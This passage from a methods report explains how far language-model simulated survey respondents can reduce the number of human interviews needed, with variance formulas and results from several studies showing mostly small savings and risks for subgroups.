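Suppose 1,000 people give an average answer of 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's average prediction is 3.40 for these people and 3.50 for 100,000 people in a census file. The sample therefore seems, by chance, to contain slightly too many people of the kinds that give low answers. With a weight λ of 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.10, from 3.10 to 3.15. The model's predictions are on average 0.30 too high for the people interviewed, but a constant error cancels out because it appears in both of the model's averages.

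Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how many interviews this saves. If the pool of predictions is very large, the only important source of uncertainty is the part of the human answers that the predictions do not explain. For n interviews, with SD(Y) and SD(f) as the standard deviations of the answers and predictions and r as the correlation between them:

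variance = [SD(Y)² + λ² SD(f)² − 2λ r SD(Y) SD(f)] / n

The best weight is λ = r × SD(Y) / SD(f). Substituting it gives:

variance = (1 − r²) × SD(Y)² / n

A survey without predictions has a variance of SD(Y)² / n, so using predictions multiplies the number of interviews needed by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 0.96, so 960 interviews give the same precision as 1,000 without predictions. At 0.6, the factor is 0.64, and 640 interviews are enough. The Columbia team's digital twins, with a correlation of 0.197, would save just under 4 percent of the interviews.

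With the wrong weight, using the simulation can be worse than ignoring it. If the correlation is 0.2 and the predictions vary 80 percent as much as the answers, a weight of 1 multiplies the variance by 1 + 0.64 − 0.32 = 1.32. The researcher would then need 1,320 interviews to match an ordinary survey of 1,000.

The r in these formulas is the same correlation across people that is used to test the person claim. Shuffling the predictions among respondents would leave the simulated distribution unchanged, but the simulation would no longer reduce the number of interviews needed. So even a user who cares only about totals needs predictions that distinguish individuals if the simulation is to replace any interviews.

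A fictional backstory matched to a real person by demographics cannot reduce the number of interviews needed by more than an ideal prediction from the same demographics would.

### Savings in real surveys

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much predictions improved precision on 83 questions from two large US surveys, using census data on more than three million people as the large pool. The best language-model predictions made the General Social Survey as precise as a survey with 2.8 percent more people, and a national health survey as precise as one with 2.6 percent more. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys did better, with gains equivalent to 7.5 and 12.2 percent more people. Gains were smaller for most social and political attitudes than for health.

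Language models were more competitive with conventional models when there was little human data to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A language model is therefore most likely to be useful for a new question, which has no earlier answers to train on.

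Correcting the simulations with human answers makes the estimates far less biased. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used four small models to simulate answers to one question about diet and two from the Pew panel. The uncorrected simulations missed the real averages by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and the best weight, the error fell to between 3 and 5 percent.

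Most of that accuracy came from the 100 people. The simulations improved precision by only about 1 to 7 percent on average, equivalent to having 101 to 107 answers instead of 100. The largest gain, 14 percent, was for the diet question, where the prompt described each person's habits using their earlier answers to the same question. Giving the predictions full weight reduced the effective number of people by 32 to 43 percent on average.

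A correction for the whole population can also make a subgroup's results worse. Tigre and Souto point out that in one of Krsteski and colleagues' tests, the correction increased the error for women by 58.5 percent while reducing it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7 percent. A researcher who reports results by group has to check the correction within each group.

### A good average can save nothing

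*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines what these users need, statistical substitutability, as the extent to which a model's predictions can reduce the human data required for a valid estimate of a particular quantity. The same model may have it for one question but not another.

They looked for it in 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing people who saw two versions of a question. They subtracted the average answer to each version before calculating the correlation, because any difference between the versions would otherwise make the twins appear to match individual people. The median correlation was 0.028.

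The framing experiment tests whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could not replace a single interview. The highest correlation, 0.26, was in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Even there, using the twins could reduce the variance by at most about 7 percent.

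The researchers then imagined a study that had reached only 90 percent of its planned sample. Predictions can make up the missing tenth only if 1 − r² is at most 0.90, so the correlation r must be at least 0.316. None of the 12 experiments had a correlation that high, and at the studies' actual sample sizes the method failed in all 500 repetitions of each experiment.

These twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the experiments had little to do with the personal information in the prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a study in which a person's party is directly relevant, the 2020 study of partisan perceptions that the Berkeley group had simulated. The real perception gaps ranged from 24 to 38 points. The table shows three of the six models.

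| Model | Average error in the perception gaps | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 points | 0.187 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 points | 0.222 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 points | 0.190 |

GPT-4.1-mini's averages were nearly three times as far from the real ones as Qwen's, yet the two models would save about the same number of interviews. No model reduced the variance by more than 6.9 percent, and that reduction required a weight estimated from the entire human sample. When the researchers estimated the weight from a smaller sample, as a real user would have to, the predictions often made the results less precise than human answers alone.

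Replacing a list of nine facts about a person with a summary of their wider record brought GPT-5.4's averages only slightly closer to the human ones and moved Qwen3.8's further away.

### Which uses survive

Simulation is still useful where an error does little harm or where the researcher can detect it. The table lists the main uses and the checks each one needs.

| Use | Check |
|---|---|
| Trying out a questionnaire | A small human pilot before the survey goes out |
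| Ranking countries or groups | Comparison with a real survey, question by question, and with a simple estimate such as the neighbors' average |
| Estimating a total | Human answers to the same question from the same population |
| Studying how values combine within people | A coverage gap near 1 against a separate human sample |
| Reducing the number of interviews | The correlation between simulated and real answers from the same people, and a trial of the savings on data held back for the purpose |

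Trying out a questionnaire requires the least of a simulation, because the researcher draws no conclusion about the population. A simulation can reveal a missing answer option or supply data for testing the analysis before any real answers arrive. It cannot replace a pilot with people, because people and models are confused by different things. For example, Wang's model read scales backwards when they were given only as numbers. The survey's real respondents would not have had this problem, because they saw cards with the options labeled.

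Simulations can also help decide which people to ask which questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier pairs of human and simulated answers to predict how much human data a new question will need. Wei and Zhu suggest that survey agencies could then ask everyone the less predictable questions and ask only part of the sample the more predictable ones.

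*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) presents a method for generating coherent sets of answers, but warns that simulated answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys when a decision has serious consequences. A total for the whole population can hide this distortion, because the simulated answers for a small group can be badly wrong without changing the total much.
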